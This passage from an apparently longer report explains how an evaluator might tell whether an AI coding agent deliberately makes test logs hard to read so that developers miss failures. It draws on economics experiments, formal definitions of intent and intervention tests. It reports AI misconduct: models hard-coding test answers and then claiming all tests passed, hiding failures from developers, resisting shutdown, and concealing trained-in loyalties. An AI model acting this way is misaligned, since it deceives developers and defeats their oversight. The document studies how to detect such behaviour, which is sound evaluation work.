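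It is more doubtful that the residual should be called "obfuscation". The paper defines the obfuscation component as complexity "intended to reduce the informativeness of the disclosure", but the equation does not measure intention. The residual is the complexity that the analysts' language and the business variables do not predict. If a company has just signed an unusually complex contract, and neither the variables nor the analysts' questions reflect it, an honest explanation of the contract will count as obfuscation.

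The residuals also average zero by construction, so some calls will always have positive residuals, and roughly half will unless the scores are very lopsided. This would be true even if every manager were doing their best to be clear. If every manager added the same 3 points of fog, the constant β₀ would absorb them and the residuals wouldn't change. The method can identify a call that is more complex than expected, but it can't measure how much obfuscation there is overall.

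The benchmark isn't fully independent of the managers either. Huang and Bushee assume that managers who want to inform will engage with analysts and so draw more complex questions from them. The information component therefore partly measures the manager's own openness, which suits Huang and Bushee's purpose. But a confusing presentation might also draw complex questions from analysts trying to understand it. This would raise the predicted score and cause obfuscation to be counted as information.

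Huang and Bushee found a pattern that fits the intentional reading. Larger residuals were followed by weaker earnings growth the next year, and the link was stronger where there were signs that the company might have manipulated its earnings. But bad news may simply be harder to explain, as with the hard-to-read annual reports of loss-making firms. A more neutral name, such as "unexplained complexity", would fit the evidence better.

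For an evaluator of AI reports, the residual is a rougher version of excess cost. It compares a speaker with what is normal for similar businesses, rather than comparing a message with a clearer version of itself. The regression is useful when nobody can write thousands of alternatives, but it is probably best for choosing which reports to examine properly.

### When complexity can inform or hide

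Complex language may even be the best way to inform. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, built a mathematical model in which a manager has news about the company and wants the highest possible share price. Some investors are experts and the rest are not. The manager can choose between three kinds of report:

- A simple report, which everyone can follow but which may lose too much detail to convey the news.
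- A complex informative report, which gives experts the full news and tells the others nothing.
- An obfuscated report, which adds irrelevant detail, so that even experts may fail to extract the news.

In one of their numerical examples, half the investors are experts. A simple report conveys the news 30% of the time, and experts can extract it from an obfuscated report 30% of the time. A randomly chosen investor then has a 50% chance of learning the news from the complex informative report, 30% from the simple one and 15% from the obfuscated one.

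A manager with very good news wants as many investors as possible to learn it and chooses the complex informative report. One with very bad news wants as few as possible to learn it and obfuscates. A manager with middling news chooses the simple report. If the news is mildly bad, obfuscating would hide more of it, but experts who can't find any news in a complex report will suspect something much worse, and the simple report avoids that suspicion. Aghamolla and Smith prove that every equilibrium of the model has this pattern, so complexity is highest at both extremes.

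They found a similar U-shape in real company reports from 1994 to 2019, which they sorted by how the share price moved when the company announced its earnings. The differences were small, with average Fog index scores varying by well under one point.

In *Managers' Choice of Disclosure Complexity*, Bertomeu (2023) has reservations about the model. It needs at least five suitably tuned parameters to produce its main result. The one equilibrium that always exists implies that investors should, on average, welcome complex reports, but studies tend to find that they react badly. The model also treats the complexity of the business as fixed, although in practice managers choose how complicated the company's transactions are. It is therefore weak evidence about how often managers obfuscate, but it shows how the same complex style can serve opposite purposes.

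A non-expert can't tell the two complex reports apart by reading them, but the outcome-only test separates them. Removing the irrelevant detail from the obfuscated report produces a clearer version. In the model, nobody can simplify the complex informative report without the risk of losing the news, so it has no clearer version and should pass.

However, the model also includes managers who have no choice about how they report. Some of them issue complex, uninformative reports, perhaps because fear of lawsuits makes them include distracting boilerplate. These complex reports make up a fifth of all reports in the numerical example. The managers who issue them would fail the outcome-only test, as deliberate obfuscators do. They also make deliberate obfuscators harder to identify, because an investor who sees such a report can't be sure that anyone meant to hide anything.

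### What a flag says about purpose

Suppose an evaluator runs the outcome-only test on 1,000 reports, and in 20 of them the sender chose the harder form in order to hinder the reader. The test flags 19 of those 20, or 95%. It also flags 147 of the other 980, or 15%, as needlessly hard. Only 19 of the 166 flagged reports, or 11%, were meant to hinder, so anyone who treats a flag as an accusation will be wrong almost nine times out of ten.

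This happens because purposeful reports are rare in the example. If there were 200 of them and the test flagged the same proportions, it would flag 190 purposeful reports and 120 others, so 61% of the flagged reports would be purposeful. Evaluators rarely know how common purposeful reports are, so they can't work out from the test's results alone how likely a flagged report is to be purposeful.

Checking for innocent causes helps only partly. Suppose the evaluator removes from the 166 flags every report whose layout is the same when all the tests pass. This might remove 100 of the 147 innocent reports, along with 4 purposeful ones whose senders kept a bad template because it suited them. Of the 62 remaining flags, 15 are purposeful. That is 24%, about double the earlier share, but most of the remaining senders still meant no harm.

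The 147 flags on innocent reports, 89% of the total, are errors only if someone takes a flag to mean that a report was made hard to read on purpose. If the evaluator measured the extra reading time correctly, all 166 flagged reports were harder to read than they needed to be. With a threshold of 5 minutes, their readers lost at least 830 minutes in total, including at least 735 on the innocent reports. A developer who wants to stop wasting readers' time should fix all 166, because fixing only the other 19 would achieve little.

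## Running the intent-based test

The 19 purposeful reports in that example differ from the other 147 flagged reports only in why the sender chose the harder form. To identify them, an evaluator needs a definition of intent that can be applied from outside the system. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes one. An agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to produce the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends the growth.

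For the 400-line log, the evaluator asks whether the agent would have sent the clear version just as readily if the developer were going to miss the three failures anyway. Ward and colleagues separate this kind of intent from intentional mental states, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide whether a coding agent has a mind.

### The formal condition

Let π be the policy the agent followed, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and let π′ be another policy it could have followed. Y is a set of outcomes, W is a set of circumstances, and EU is the utility the agent expects. The main condition is:

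EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed as under π in W)

The left side is what the agent expects from the policy it chose. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in Y still turned out as they would under π. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if the inequality holds and no smaller Y or W would make it hold.

Requiring Y to be as small as possible excludes side effects. In another of their examples, Alice donates to charity for several reasons, and donating also signs her up for a newsletter. The inequality holds with or without the newsletter in Y, so the smallest Y leaves it out, which means she did not intend to get it.

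The same requirement on W excludes misses that happen by luck. Suppose that on some days the developer is too busy to open any report and approves everything. The failures go unnoticed on those days whatever the agent sends, so guaranteeing a miss adds nothing, and the agent doesn't intend those misses.

### Where the definition comes from

Most of this structure comes from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Roughly, they hold that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. They first identify the variables the agent intended to affect, using an inequality and a smallest set much like those above. They then identify the value it intended to bring about, which must be the best one it thought possible.

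Ward and colleagues keep the first stage and replace the second, because the agent may have no control over the best possible value. They describe a recommendation algorithm that shows a user addictive videos to increase watching time. The algorithm would do best if the user fell asleep with the app running, but it can't cause that. Under the older definition, the algorithm intends only the watching that happens while the user sleeps, whereas under the newer one it intends only the watching that it causes.

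The comparison also depends on the set of alternatives the evaluator considers, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the reference set. In their example, someone can save George, save both Tom and Jim but ruin a pair of new shoes, or do nothing. The person values saving George at 9 and saving Tom and Jim at 8.5, but would value saving Tom and Jim at 19 if the shoes were safe. The person saves George. If the evaluator compares this choice only with doing nothing, the shoes don't affect the comparison. Comparing it with saving Tom and Jim shows that the person intended to protect the shoes. For the log, the reference set therefore has to include a clear version of the same content, which the evaluator already has from the outcome-only test.

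Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, drew on criminal law to list requirements for a definition of intent, and Ward and colleagues designed their definition to meet several of them. An agent must have foreseen an intended result as possible, but the result needn't have been likely. An assassin who hits a target from very far away still intended to hit it, and an agent that had only a small chance of hiding the failures can still have intended to hide them. An agent also intends the means to its intended ends. If it wants approval and can get it only when the developer misses the failures, it also intends the developer to miss them.

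### The payoffs behind the log

Suppose agent B values approval at 10 and counts the effort of writing the opening line as a loss of 0.1. With the bare log, the developer misses the failures 70% of the time and approves, so the log is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 to the agent. With the clear version, the developer always sees the failures and refuses, so it is worth 0 − 0.1 = −0.1.

If the developer were guaranteed to miss the failures as often with the clear version as with the log, the clear version would be worth 7 − 0.1 = 6.9. That is less than the log's 7, so the miss alone doesn't explain the choice. If only the saved effort were guaranteed, the clear version would be worth 0. If both were guaranteed, it would be worth 7, the same as the log. The smallest set of guaranteed outcomes that makes the clear version as good as the log contains both, so agent B intends the miss and the saved effort.

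Another agent gets a flat 10 whatever the developer decides. Sending the log is worth 10 to this agent, and sending the clear version is worth 9.9 because it takes more effort. If the saved effort were guaranteed, the clear version would also be worth 10, with no need to guarantee that the developer misses the failures. The flat-paid agent therefore intends only to save effort, even though it sends the same log and the developer misses the same failures.

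The definition doesn't account for how much each reason matters to the agent. Agent B gains 7 from the misses and only 0.1 from the saved effort, but it intends both in the same sense. An evaluator who reports that the agent "also intended to save effort" is correct, but could easily give the impression that saving effort mattered more to the agent than it did.

The verdict can also depend on how the evaluator divides up the outcomes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of someone who diverts a runaway trolley into one person to save five others. If their model has separate variables for the collision and the person's death, whoever diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death. If one variable covers both, they intend the death too. Similarly, suppose an agent sends a long log only because it wants to look thorough. An evaluator who treats "long log and missed failures"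 as a single outcome will conclude that the agent intended the failures to be missed. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects more generally that even with an agreed definition of intention, people can disagree about what counts as wanting something. Treating the log's length and the missed failures as separate outcomes still removes the most obvious source of disagreement.

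### Watching whether the agent changes course

An evaluator can't look up an agent's payoffs, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test. The evaluator fixes some outcomes, so that they happen whatever the agent does, and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller set of fixed outcomes would have produced a change, the agent intended them. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* states the same idea as a practical question: would the agent have chosen differently if the outcome were going to happen regardless?

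Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree under two assumptions. The agent must choose the best policy for its own goals under every such intervention, and it must keep its original policy only if that policy is strictly better than the alternative. The second assumption matters for agent B because each version of the report is worth exactly 7 when the miss and the saved effort are both guaranteed. The proof needs the agent to switch when there is a tie, but a real agent might well keep its original policy.

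The evaluator can rarely test every combination of outcomes. Ward and colleagues apply their test to an agent that other researchers had trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the far right of the level. When those researchers put a coin directly in front of the agent, it kept running to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that the agent didn't intend to get the coin, but they note that unless they check every combination, the result shows only that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason on its own.

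### Make the clear form cheap first

Because of this limitation, an evaluator testing the log can wrongly clear an agent that was hiding the failures. Suppose the evaluator guarantees the miss and checks whether the agent switches to the clear version. Agent B was hiding the failures, but it won't switch, because the log also takes less effort to produce. The log is still worth 7, and the clear version only 6.9.

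The evaluator can solve this by compensating the agent for the extra effort of writing clearly before running the test. Suppose the reward for the clear version leaves the agent with a net gain of 0.1 after subtracting the effort of writing it. The table shows what each version is then worth to the two agents.

| Situation | Agent B: log | Agent B: clear | Flat-paid agent: log | Flat-paid agent: clear |
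| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No changes | 7 | −0.1 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Miss guaranteed | 7 | 6.9 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Clear form subsidised | 7 | 0.1 | 10 | 10.1 |
| Clear form subsidised and miss guaranteed | 7 | 7.1 | 10 | 10.1 |

Without the subsidy, both agents send the log whether or not the miss is guaranteed. With the subsidy, the flat-paid agent writes clearly from the start, while Agent B switches to clear writing only once the miss is guaranteed, at 7.1 against 7.

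The subsidy should be small. If it were more than 7, agent B would also write clearly from the start and look innocent. Even with a subsidy of 0.1, the test would miss an agent that gained only 0.05 from hiding the failures, though that agent would be easy to reform.

The evaluator can't charge a language model money, so in practice they change how much work each version takes. They can give the agent both the clear version and the bare log ready-made and let it send either with one command. If the agent uses pytest, the clear version is already easier to send because pytest prints a summary by default. If both versions take equal work, the evaluator can break the tie by making the bare log slightly harder to send.

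Real models do seem to prefer options that take less effort. *Model Incrimination*, which investigates why models behave suspiciously, traces the shortcuts taken by Kimi K2 Thinking to this preference. An evaluator who ignored it could easily mistake effort-saving for concealment, or miss concealment because the option that hid information was also the easier one.

One reason can also mask the effect of another when effort isn't involved. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. The company's documents showed that its main client was using its product for surveillance in Myanmar, and the model warned the investors in 65% of runs. Changing the country to Sweden made no difference at first, but it noticeably lowered the warning rate once the researchers had also removed several of the other reasons for concern.

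The trap doesn't arise when the AI would already prefer the honest action if it had nothing to gain by deceiving. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) describes a game in which a weak player can either retreat, which it prefers, or defend in order to look strong. Retreating provokes an attack and is worth 1, while defending prevents one and is worth 2. If the opponent were guaranteed not to attack, retreating would be worth 3, so the player would switch without any added reward for retreating. Sahbane and colleagues could check for deception automatically by going through every possible setting of the game, which would be infeasible for a coding agent.

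### When the intervention changes something else

Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural test on GPT-4, a model from 2023. A user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They took this change in advice as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical help.

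In a second demonstration, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already mentioned a banana, it simply agreed that this was a good choice. If the user had mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting. This control shows that naming just any fruit didn't stop the hints.

The behavioural definition gave the wrong result in a third case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Under the definition, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped translating once the user already knew how.

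Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it hadn't intended to teach anyone to make it. Or it may have known all along, and the mention of C-4 may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Under either explanation, the added sentence fixed an outcome but also changed what GPT-4 knew or how much weight it gave to avoiding harm.

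The same thing could easily happen with the log. If the evaluator tells an agent that the developer will miss the failures whatever it sends, the agent also learns that the failures matter and that somebody is thinking about them. It might add the opening line out of alarm, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the agent had been hiding the failures before.

The evaluator can check this by also guaranteeing the opposite outcome, telling the agent that a separate program will show the developer every failure. The log is then worth 0 to agent B, against 0.1 for the subsidised clear version, so agent B should switch in this case too. This follows Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rough idea, because the choice of report no longer affects whether the developer misses anything. An alarmed agent has much less reason to add the line, since the developer will see the failures anyway. The evaluator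 should also try an irrelevant guarantee of about the same length, such as one about the tests' running times. This should not change agent B's choice.

Singh and colleagues found that changing the prompt or the environment was by far their most effective way to test a suspected motive, but they share the reservation that it is hard to know what each change actually altered. Some causes are also hard to guess. In one of their cases, DeepSeek R1 deceived to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had written for it. An agent that has already sent several bare logs in a session may likewise send another to stay consistent, so the test should begin in a fresh session.

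Small differences in wording can greatly change a model's behavior. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a setting in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had resisted shutdown. The resistance looked like self-preservation, but it vanished when the researchers stated clearly that allowing shutdown took priority over the task. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, whose resistance depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was and where it appeared. Models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than in the user's message. An evaluator should therefore try several wordings of the guarantee and put them all in the same place.

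The models may also detect that they are being tested. In the investor email experiment, fewer than 10% of runs contained an explicit remark about being in a test, and the model warned investors about equally often in those runs and in the others. This is mildly reassuring, but it covers only one model and only explicit remarks.

The evaluator can withhold a verdict when the results conflict. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a method that scores how far a system's behaviour appears intentional and how much influence the system had over events. If the influence is too small, or the intention score falls between two thresholds, the method returns no conclusion. It then generates and tests similar scenarios, up to a set limit. The same approach would suit the log, since an agent that switches under one wording but not another provides very little evidence about its intent.

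### Burdens foreseen but not wanted

The flat-paid agent may know that the developer will probably miss the failures. It still passes the intent-based test, because hiding them isn't its reason for sending the log. Many people will feel that the test is too lenient here.

Some of these cases fit what criminal law calls oblique intent, which covers side effects that someone knows are virtually certain. Direct intent covers what they are trying to bring about. The standard example of oblique intent is a plane owner who puts a bomb on board to collect the insurance. He isn't trying to kill the passengers, but he knows they will die if the bomb explodes. Ashton's *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) shows that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition doesn't count the deaths as intended, and adds a rule that does.

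Under the added rule, an agent obliquely intends a side effect if it believes the effect's probability is above a chosen level, either given the action or given that the agent gets what it wants. The second condition covers a bomb with only a 1.5% chance of exploding, because the passengers will die in every case where the owner can collect the insurance. Once the agent's direct aim has been established, the rule doesn't use the agent's utility, so it may be easier to apply.

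The rule would still not cover the flat-paid agent. The agent saves the effort every time, but the developer misses the failures in only 70% of cases, well short of virtual certainty. The rule would probably apply if the figure were 99%. At 70%, the closest legal idea is recklessness, which Ashton describes as consciously taking an unreasonable risk. To show recklessness, the evaluator would need evidence that the agent had foreseen the risk, and could perhaps get it by asking the agent to predict how many developers would find the failures.

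Ashton's other paper defines direct intent more broadly, in a way that would catch this agent. A result can count as an aim if the agent could have done something that it knew was less likely to cause that result. Ashton defends this as what courts do when they can't see inside the accused's head. For example, someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head can hardly deny meaning harm. But because a clear version of the report was always less likely to make the reader miss the information, an agent that foresaw the miss would nearly always count as intending it. The intent-based test would then become the outcome-only test with the added requirement that the agent foresaw the outcome. Ward and colleagues' definition fits the intent-based test better because it counts only results the agent wanted as intended.

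Neither kind of intent covers accidents. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) describes a submarine that honestly signals the location of a minefield to another submarine over a noisy channel. The other submarine forms a false belief, but the sender hasn't deceived it. Likewise, an agent hasn't deceived the developer if the developer's screen happens to cut off its opening line.

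### Habits with no goal behind them

Agent A pastes the full log after every run. If the evaluator makes a clear version easier to produce and guarantees that developers will miss the failure either way, agent A will probably keep pasting the log, so the test finds no intent to hide the failure. This result is correct about the agent's reasons, but it doesn't explain where the habit came from. Training may have made the habit common because developers missed failures, and whether that history can substitute for intent is a separate question.

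A more worrying possibility is an agent that learned to hide failures and now does so automatically. The behavioural test will miss this agent because it no longer adapts to changes in its situation, which violates the first assumption behind Ward and colleagues' proof. The better an agent is at adapting, the more strongly a failure to switch behaviour suggests that it did not intend to hide information.

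Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition can also make the opposite error, attributing intent to almost anything that adapts. For example, a simple script might print the full log unless another program has already saved a copy. Because the script doesn't print the log when a saved copy is guaranteed, the definition implies that it intends to have the log saved. Most people would attribute that intention to the programmer instead. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* similarly assesses intent at the level of design, based on whether the algorithm was built that way in order to cause the outcome.

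### The agent's own account

Agent B might write in its reasoning that the developer only skims the first screen, so the bare log is more likely to get the change approved. If that reasoning really influenced its choice, this is about the strongest evidence of intent an evaluator is likely to get.

Changing a sentence in a model's reasoning can often change what it does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers stopped a model partway through its reasoning about a move on a grid and inserted a sentence stating that the model's second choice was the correct move. In the 201 cases they analysed, the model always switched to that move if its confidence in its current choice was below 0.7. It still switched in 62.5% of cases when its confidence was at least 0.95. Telling a model the correct answer is an unusually strong influence, so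 this doesn't show that every sentence in its reasoning matters. But an evaluator could remove agent B's remark about the first screen, let the agent continue, and see whether it still sends the bare log.

A model's written reasoning can also omit its most important reason or bury it among others. In the investor email experiment, Kimi K2.5 gave many reasons for its warnings. Removing the ethical concerns had the largest effect of any single change, cutting the rate from 65% to 35%, although ethics wasn't the reason the model cited most often. *Model Incrimination* therefore uses written reasoning to suggest explanations, then tests them by changing the environment. Anthropic's automated system CHIVE similarly judges an explanation by whether it predicts what a model will do when the prompt changes. If an agent says it sent the full log because the developer likes complete records, and that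 explanation is right, it should stop sending full logs when it learns that the developer prefers summaries.

Finding nothing suspicious in the reasoning is weaker evidence. *Model Incrimination* looked for signs that Kimi K2 Thinking believed its shortcuts went against the user's wishes. It found none, but the signs could have been missing for other reasons, which limited the researchers' confidence that the model had no such belief.

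Asking an agent what it would do is even less reliable. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash chose a shortcut in only two of 200 hypothetical dilemmas, but it cheated in all 120 attempts at real coding tasks with a contradictory test. In one attempt, it added a line that returned the expected answer for the exact input in the test, then reported that all tests had passed. It never explained the contradiction. Kimi K3 never chose a shortcut in the dilemmas but cheated in 83 of its 120 coding attempts. In 70 of those 83, it explained the problem and asked the team to correct the test. Gemini's silence is consistent with either an intention to hide the cheating or a habit of reporting only the final result, and the study didn't set out to distinguish between them.

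A direct denial is also weak evidence. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, that the models don't admit to when asked because they were trained not to. Ordinary models may therefore be more forthcoming, but an evaluator usually can't tell which kind they are questioning.

Admissions can be wrong as well. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put an unrelated word into a model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called it an accident. The researchers then added a pattern representing the word to the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) from before the answer. The model now claimed that it had meant to say the word, and sometimes made up a plausible reason.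 So a model's reports of its intentions draw to some extent on its earlier internal states and aren't just guesses from the text. But they can still be false, and the researchers knew this claim was false only because they had inserted the word themselves.

Examining activations may help to identify a model trained to hide failures. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after further training on a narrow subject, and could identify the subject from the differences in activations. An evaluator who has both versions of a coding agent could look for signs of training on concealment. The traces would probably be harder to read after ordinary training, which covers thousands of subjects. Even a clear trace would only make concealment a more plausible explanation for this log. The evaluator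 would still need to make the clear version easy to produce, ensure that the reader would miss the failure in the hard-to-read version, and see what the agent sends.

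## Inferring purpose from many messages

A single bare log is weak evidence of purpose, because an agent might send one out of habit, in haste or to conceal something. A hundred logs can provide stronger evidence. An agent that sends bare logs out of habit should send them about equally often whether or not it benefits from the developer missing something, while an agent that wants to hide failures should send more of them when it does benefit. The evaluator can look for this difference without deciding why the agent sent any particular log.

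### Hiding a number in a sum

Economists have made this kind of comparison with people. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) had 294 subjects play 30 rounds of a game in randomly matched pairs. In each round, a computer drew a secret number from 1 to 10 and showed it to one player, the sender. The sender had to report it truthfully but could choose how long the report was, from 1 to 20 numbers. A report of length 1 contained the secret number itself, while a report of length 20 contained 20 computer-generated numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to it. The other player, the receiver, saw the report and had 60 seconds to guess the secret number without a calculator or scratch paper.

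The sender wanted a high guess and the receiver wanted an accurate one. Whatever the secret number was, the sender earned 110 points for a guess of 10 and 38 for a guess of 5, but lost 54 for a guess of 1. The receiver earned 110 points for a correct guess and 102 for missing by one, but lost 54 for missing by nine. Each player earned a dollar for every 150 points.

In theory, complicated reports shouldn't help the sender, because of what economists call unravelling. A sender with a 10 will report it plainly, so receivers should assume that a complicated report means 9 or less. That gives a sender with a 9 a reason to report plainly too, and the same logic continues down to 1.

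In practice, senders used short reports less than half the time. The table shows how senders reported some of the secret numbers and what receivers guessed on average.

| Secret number | Sender used 15 or more numbers | Sender used 5 or fewer | Average guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 72.8% | 14.5% | 2.18 |
| 2 | 72.1% | 11.5% | 2.92 |
| 6 | 25.4% | 45.5% | 6.03 |
| 9 | 12.8% | 72.9% | 8.63 |
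| 10 | 9.4% | 79.6% | 9.60 |

Long reports worked because receivers made mistakes that helped senders with low numbers. The average error was 0.24 for reports of length 1 and 1.28 for reports of length 20. The average secret number behind a report of length 20 was 3.46, but receivers guessed 4.11 on average. Part of this gap arose because the computer entered a random guess for receivers who ran out of time. Those who answered in time still guessed 0.48 too high on average.

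Jin and colleagues examined two possible explanations for these errors, naivety and overconfidence. After the last round, they asked all 294 subjects to estimate the average secret number behind the longest reports, those with 16 to 20 numbers. They counted the 12.6% who guessed too high as naive. Of the 160 subjects who also took a four-question adding test, they counted 33.8% as overconfident because these subjects thought they had answered more questions correctly than they had. Receivers who were more naive or more overconfident guessed too high by a larger amount.

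Most subjects understood that long reports usually meant low numbers. Their average estimate for the longest reports was 2.5, below the true average of 3.6, yet their guesses for such reports during the game averaged 4.2. Overconfidence may explain the difference. A receiver who hurriedly adds 20 numbers and gets 7 should doubt the answer, because senders rarely present a 7 that way, but an overconfident receiver trusts the sum. Jin and colleagues found that a statistical model of the guesses predicted them much better with overconfidence added than with naivety added. If developers are similar, warning them that long logs often conceal failures may not help those who are sure they would have noticed one.

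Senders also adjusted to the payoffs as they gained experience. Those with a 10 shortened their reports from an average length of 5.8 in the first ten rounds to 2.5 in the last ten. Those with a 1 lengthened theirs from 14.5 to 16.0. A fixed habit wouldn't produce these opposite changes.

### Why the game isolates purpose

The game rules out most of the innocent explanations for a hard-to-read message. A long report takes the sender no more effort than a short one, because the computer generates the numbers. A long report also gives the receiver no extra information, so the sender can't have meant it for a reader who wanted more detail. And a 1 is as easy to state as a 10, whereas in company reports bad news may be harder to explain than good news.

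The random draw rules out differences between people as the explanation. If some subjects liked long reports, they would have been about as likely to draw a 10 as a 1. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared choices made by the same sender. The draw changes only what the sender gains from a mistake, which is roughly what an evaluator does in the intent-based test.

Even so, a single long report proves little. Some senders with a 10 (9.4%) used at least 15 numbers, which usually lowered their own earnings. Jin and colleagues suggest that these senders were confused or spiteful. There was some evidence of confusion, since subjects who did this more often were slightly more likely to badly misread simple reports. A confused sender with a 1 might send a long report too, and that report would look exactly like a deliberate attempt to hide the number.

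De Clippel and Rozen built such accidents into the rules of a related game. A sender could make the receiver count red and blue balls in a display to find the number, but the game carried out the sender's choice only with a certain probability, so the receiver couldn't tell whether the sender had chosen the display. Rozen reports in *Communication, Perception and Strategic Obfuscation* that a large majority of senders obfuscated strategically. According to Jin and colleagues, obfuscating can be the best strategy in de Clippel and Rozen's game even against fully rational receivers, because the accidents and the effort of counting together stop the unravelling.

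### Hiding bad news or polishing good news

Bad news can be harder to read than good news even if nobody made it so on purpose. In an experiment reported in *Firm performance, reporting goals, and language choices in narrative disclosures* (Asay, Libby and Rennekamp, 2018), experienced managers wrote less readable reports about bad news than about good news, but only when they had a stronger motive to make themselves look good.

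Asay and colleagues concluded that the difference, which looks like concealment, arose mainly because the managers tried to make the good news more readable. For the bad news, the managers instead wrote more about the future, offered causes for the poor results, and used more passive verbs and fewer personal pronouns.

To tell whether a writer hid bad news or polished good news, an evaluator needs a baseline of neutral news, meaning news the writer doesn't care whether readers notice. Suppose readers need 12 minutes to find the main fact in a bad-news report and 5 minutes in a good-news report. If they need 5 minutes for neutral news, the writer made the bad news harder to read. If they need 12 minutes, the writer polished the good news and wrote the bad news in the usual way. A figure in between suggests some of each. The comparison works only if the three kinds of news are equally hard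 to explain.

A writer who polishes only the good news can still fail the outcome-only test. The 5-minute report suggests the writer could have presented the bad news just as clearly. If so, the excess is 7 minutes, which is above the 5-minute threshold used earlier. The writer passes the intent-based test if they put in extra effort where it was worthwhile and wrote normally elsewhere.

The number game has the same ambiguity. Senders with a 10 gained from being clear, so comparing them with senders who had a 1 mixes polishing with hiding. Senders with a secret number of 6 provide a baseline, because a long report neither helped nor hurt them much. Receivers who answered in time guessed 6.04 on average from reports of 15 or more numbers. Senders with a 6 used such reports 25.4% of the time. Senders with a 1 did so 47 percentage points more often, and senders with a 10 did so 16 points less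 often. Hiding therefore seems to account for about three-quarters of the gap between them, the reverse of what Asay and colleagues found. The baseline is imperfect because some senders with a 6 may have expected a long report to help, in which case the true share due to hiding is larger.

### One hundred matched cases

An evaluator can run a similar experiment on a coding agent. They collect 100 test logs, each with three failures, and give the agent each log twice, in separate sessions. In one session, the instructions say that the task is complete when the developer approves the change, so the agent gains if the developer misses the failures. In the other, the task is complete when the agent sends a report, whatever the developer decides. Both sets of instructions should be about the same length and mention the developer equally often. In both sessions, the agent has one ready-made command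 for sending the bare log and another for sending the log with an opening summary.

The second set of instructions gives the agent no stake in what the developer notices. If the evaluator rewarded the agent for making the failures obvious, the comparison would again fail to separate hiding from polishing.

Suppose the agent sends the bare log in 62 of the 100 cases where hiding pays and in 20 of the 100 where it doesn't. The difference is 42 percentage points. Treating the two groups as independent, the 95% margin of error is:

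1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 100) ≈ 0.12

So the difference is 42 points, plus or minus 12. With ten cases in each group and the same percentages, the margin would be about 39 points, and the evaluator could barely rule out chance.

The evaluator can do slightly better by tracking how the agent presented each log in both sessions. For example, the agent might have sent the bare log in both sessions for 18 logs, only when it gained from hiding for 44, only when it didn't gain for 2, and in neither session for 36. The totals are still 62 and 20, but the margin of error falls to about 10 points because each log is compared with itself.

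This is firmer evidence than the statistical split of complexity on earnings calls, because here the evaluator decides which cases carry the incentive.

### How many of the hard messages the incentive explains

If the incentive never makes a message clearer, the agent would have sent about 20 of the 62 bare logs without the incentive. The other 42, or about 68% of the bare logs, are due to the incentive. The 95% range for this share, from sampling error, is roughly 51% to 79%.

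The assumption could easily be false. When approval matters, an agent might choose the clear version because it expects a bare log to make the developer suspicious. Managers with mildly bad news behave similarly in Aghamolla and Smith's model.

If the assumption fails, the true share is higher, so 68% is a minimum, apart from sampling error. Suppose the incentive makes the agent switch from the bare log to the clear version in 10 cases. Then only 10 of the original 20 bare logs would have been bare with or without the incentive, and the incentive explains the other 52 of the 62, or 84%.

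But effects in opposite directions can also cancel out. If the incentive made 20 reports harder to read and 20 others clearer, the two groups would contain equal numbers of bare logs. An evaluator would then be wrong to conclude that the incentive had no effect.

These percentages don't identify which bare logs were due to the incentive. An evaluator who picked one of the 62 at random and blamed the incentive would be wrong about a third of the time, if the 68% figure is right. The evaluator can learn more about one case by repeating it. If the agent sends the bare log in 18 of 20 runs when hiding pays and in 2 of 20 when it doesn't, then by the same calculation about 89% of the 18 would be due to the incentive. The evaluator can then be more confident about that case, but any one of the 18 could still be a log the agent would have sent without the incentive.

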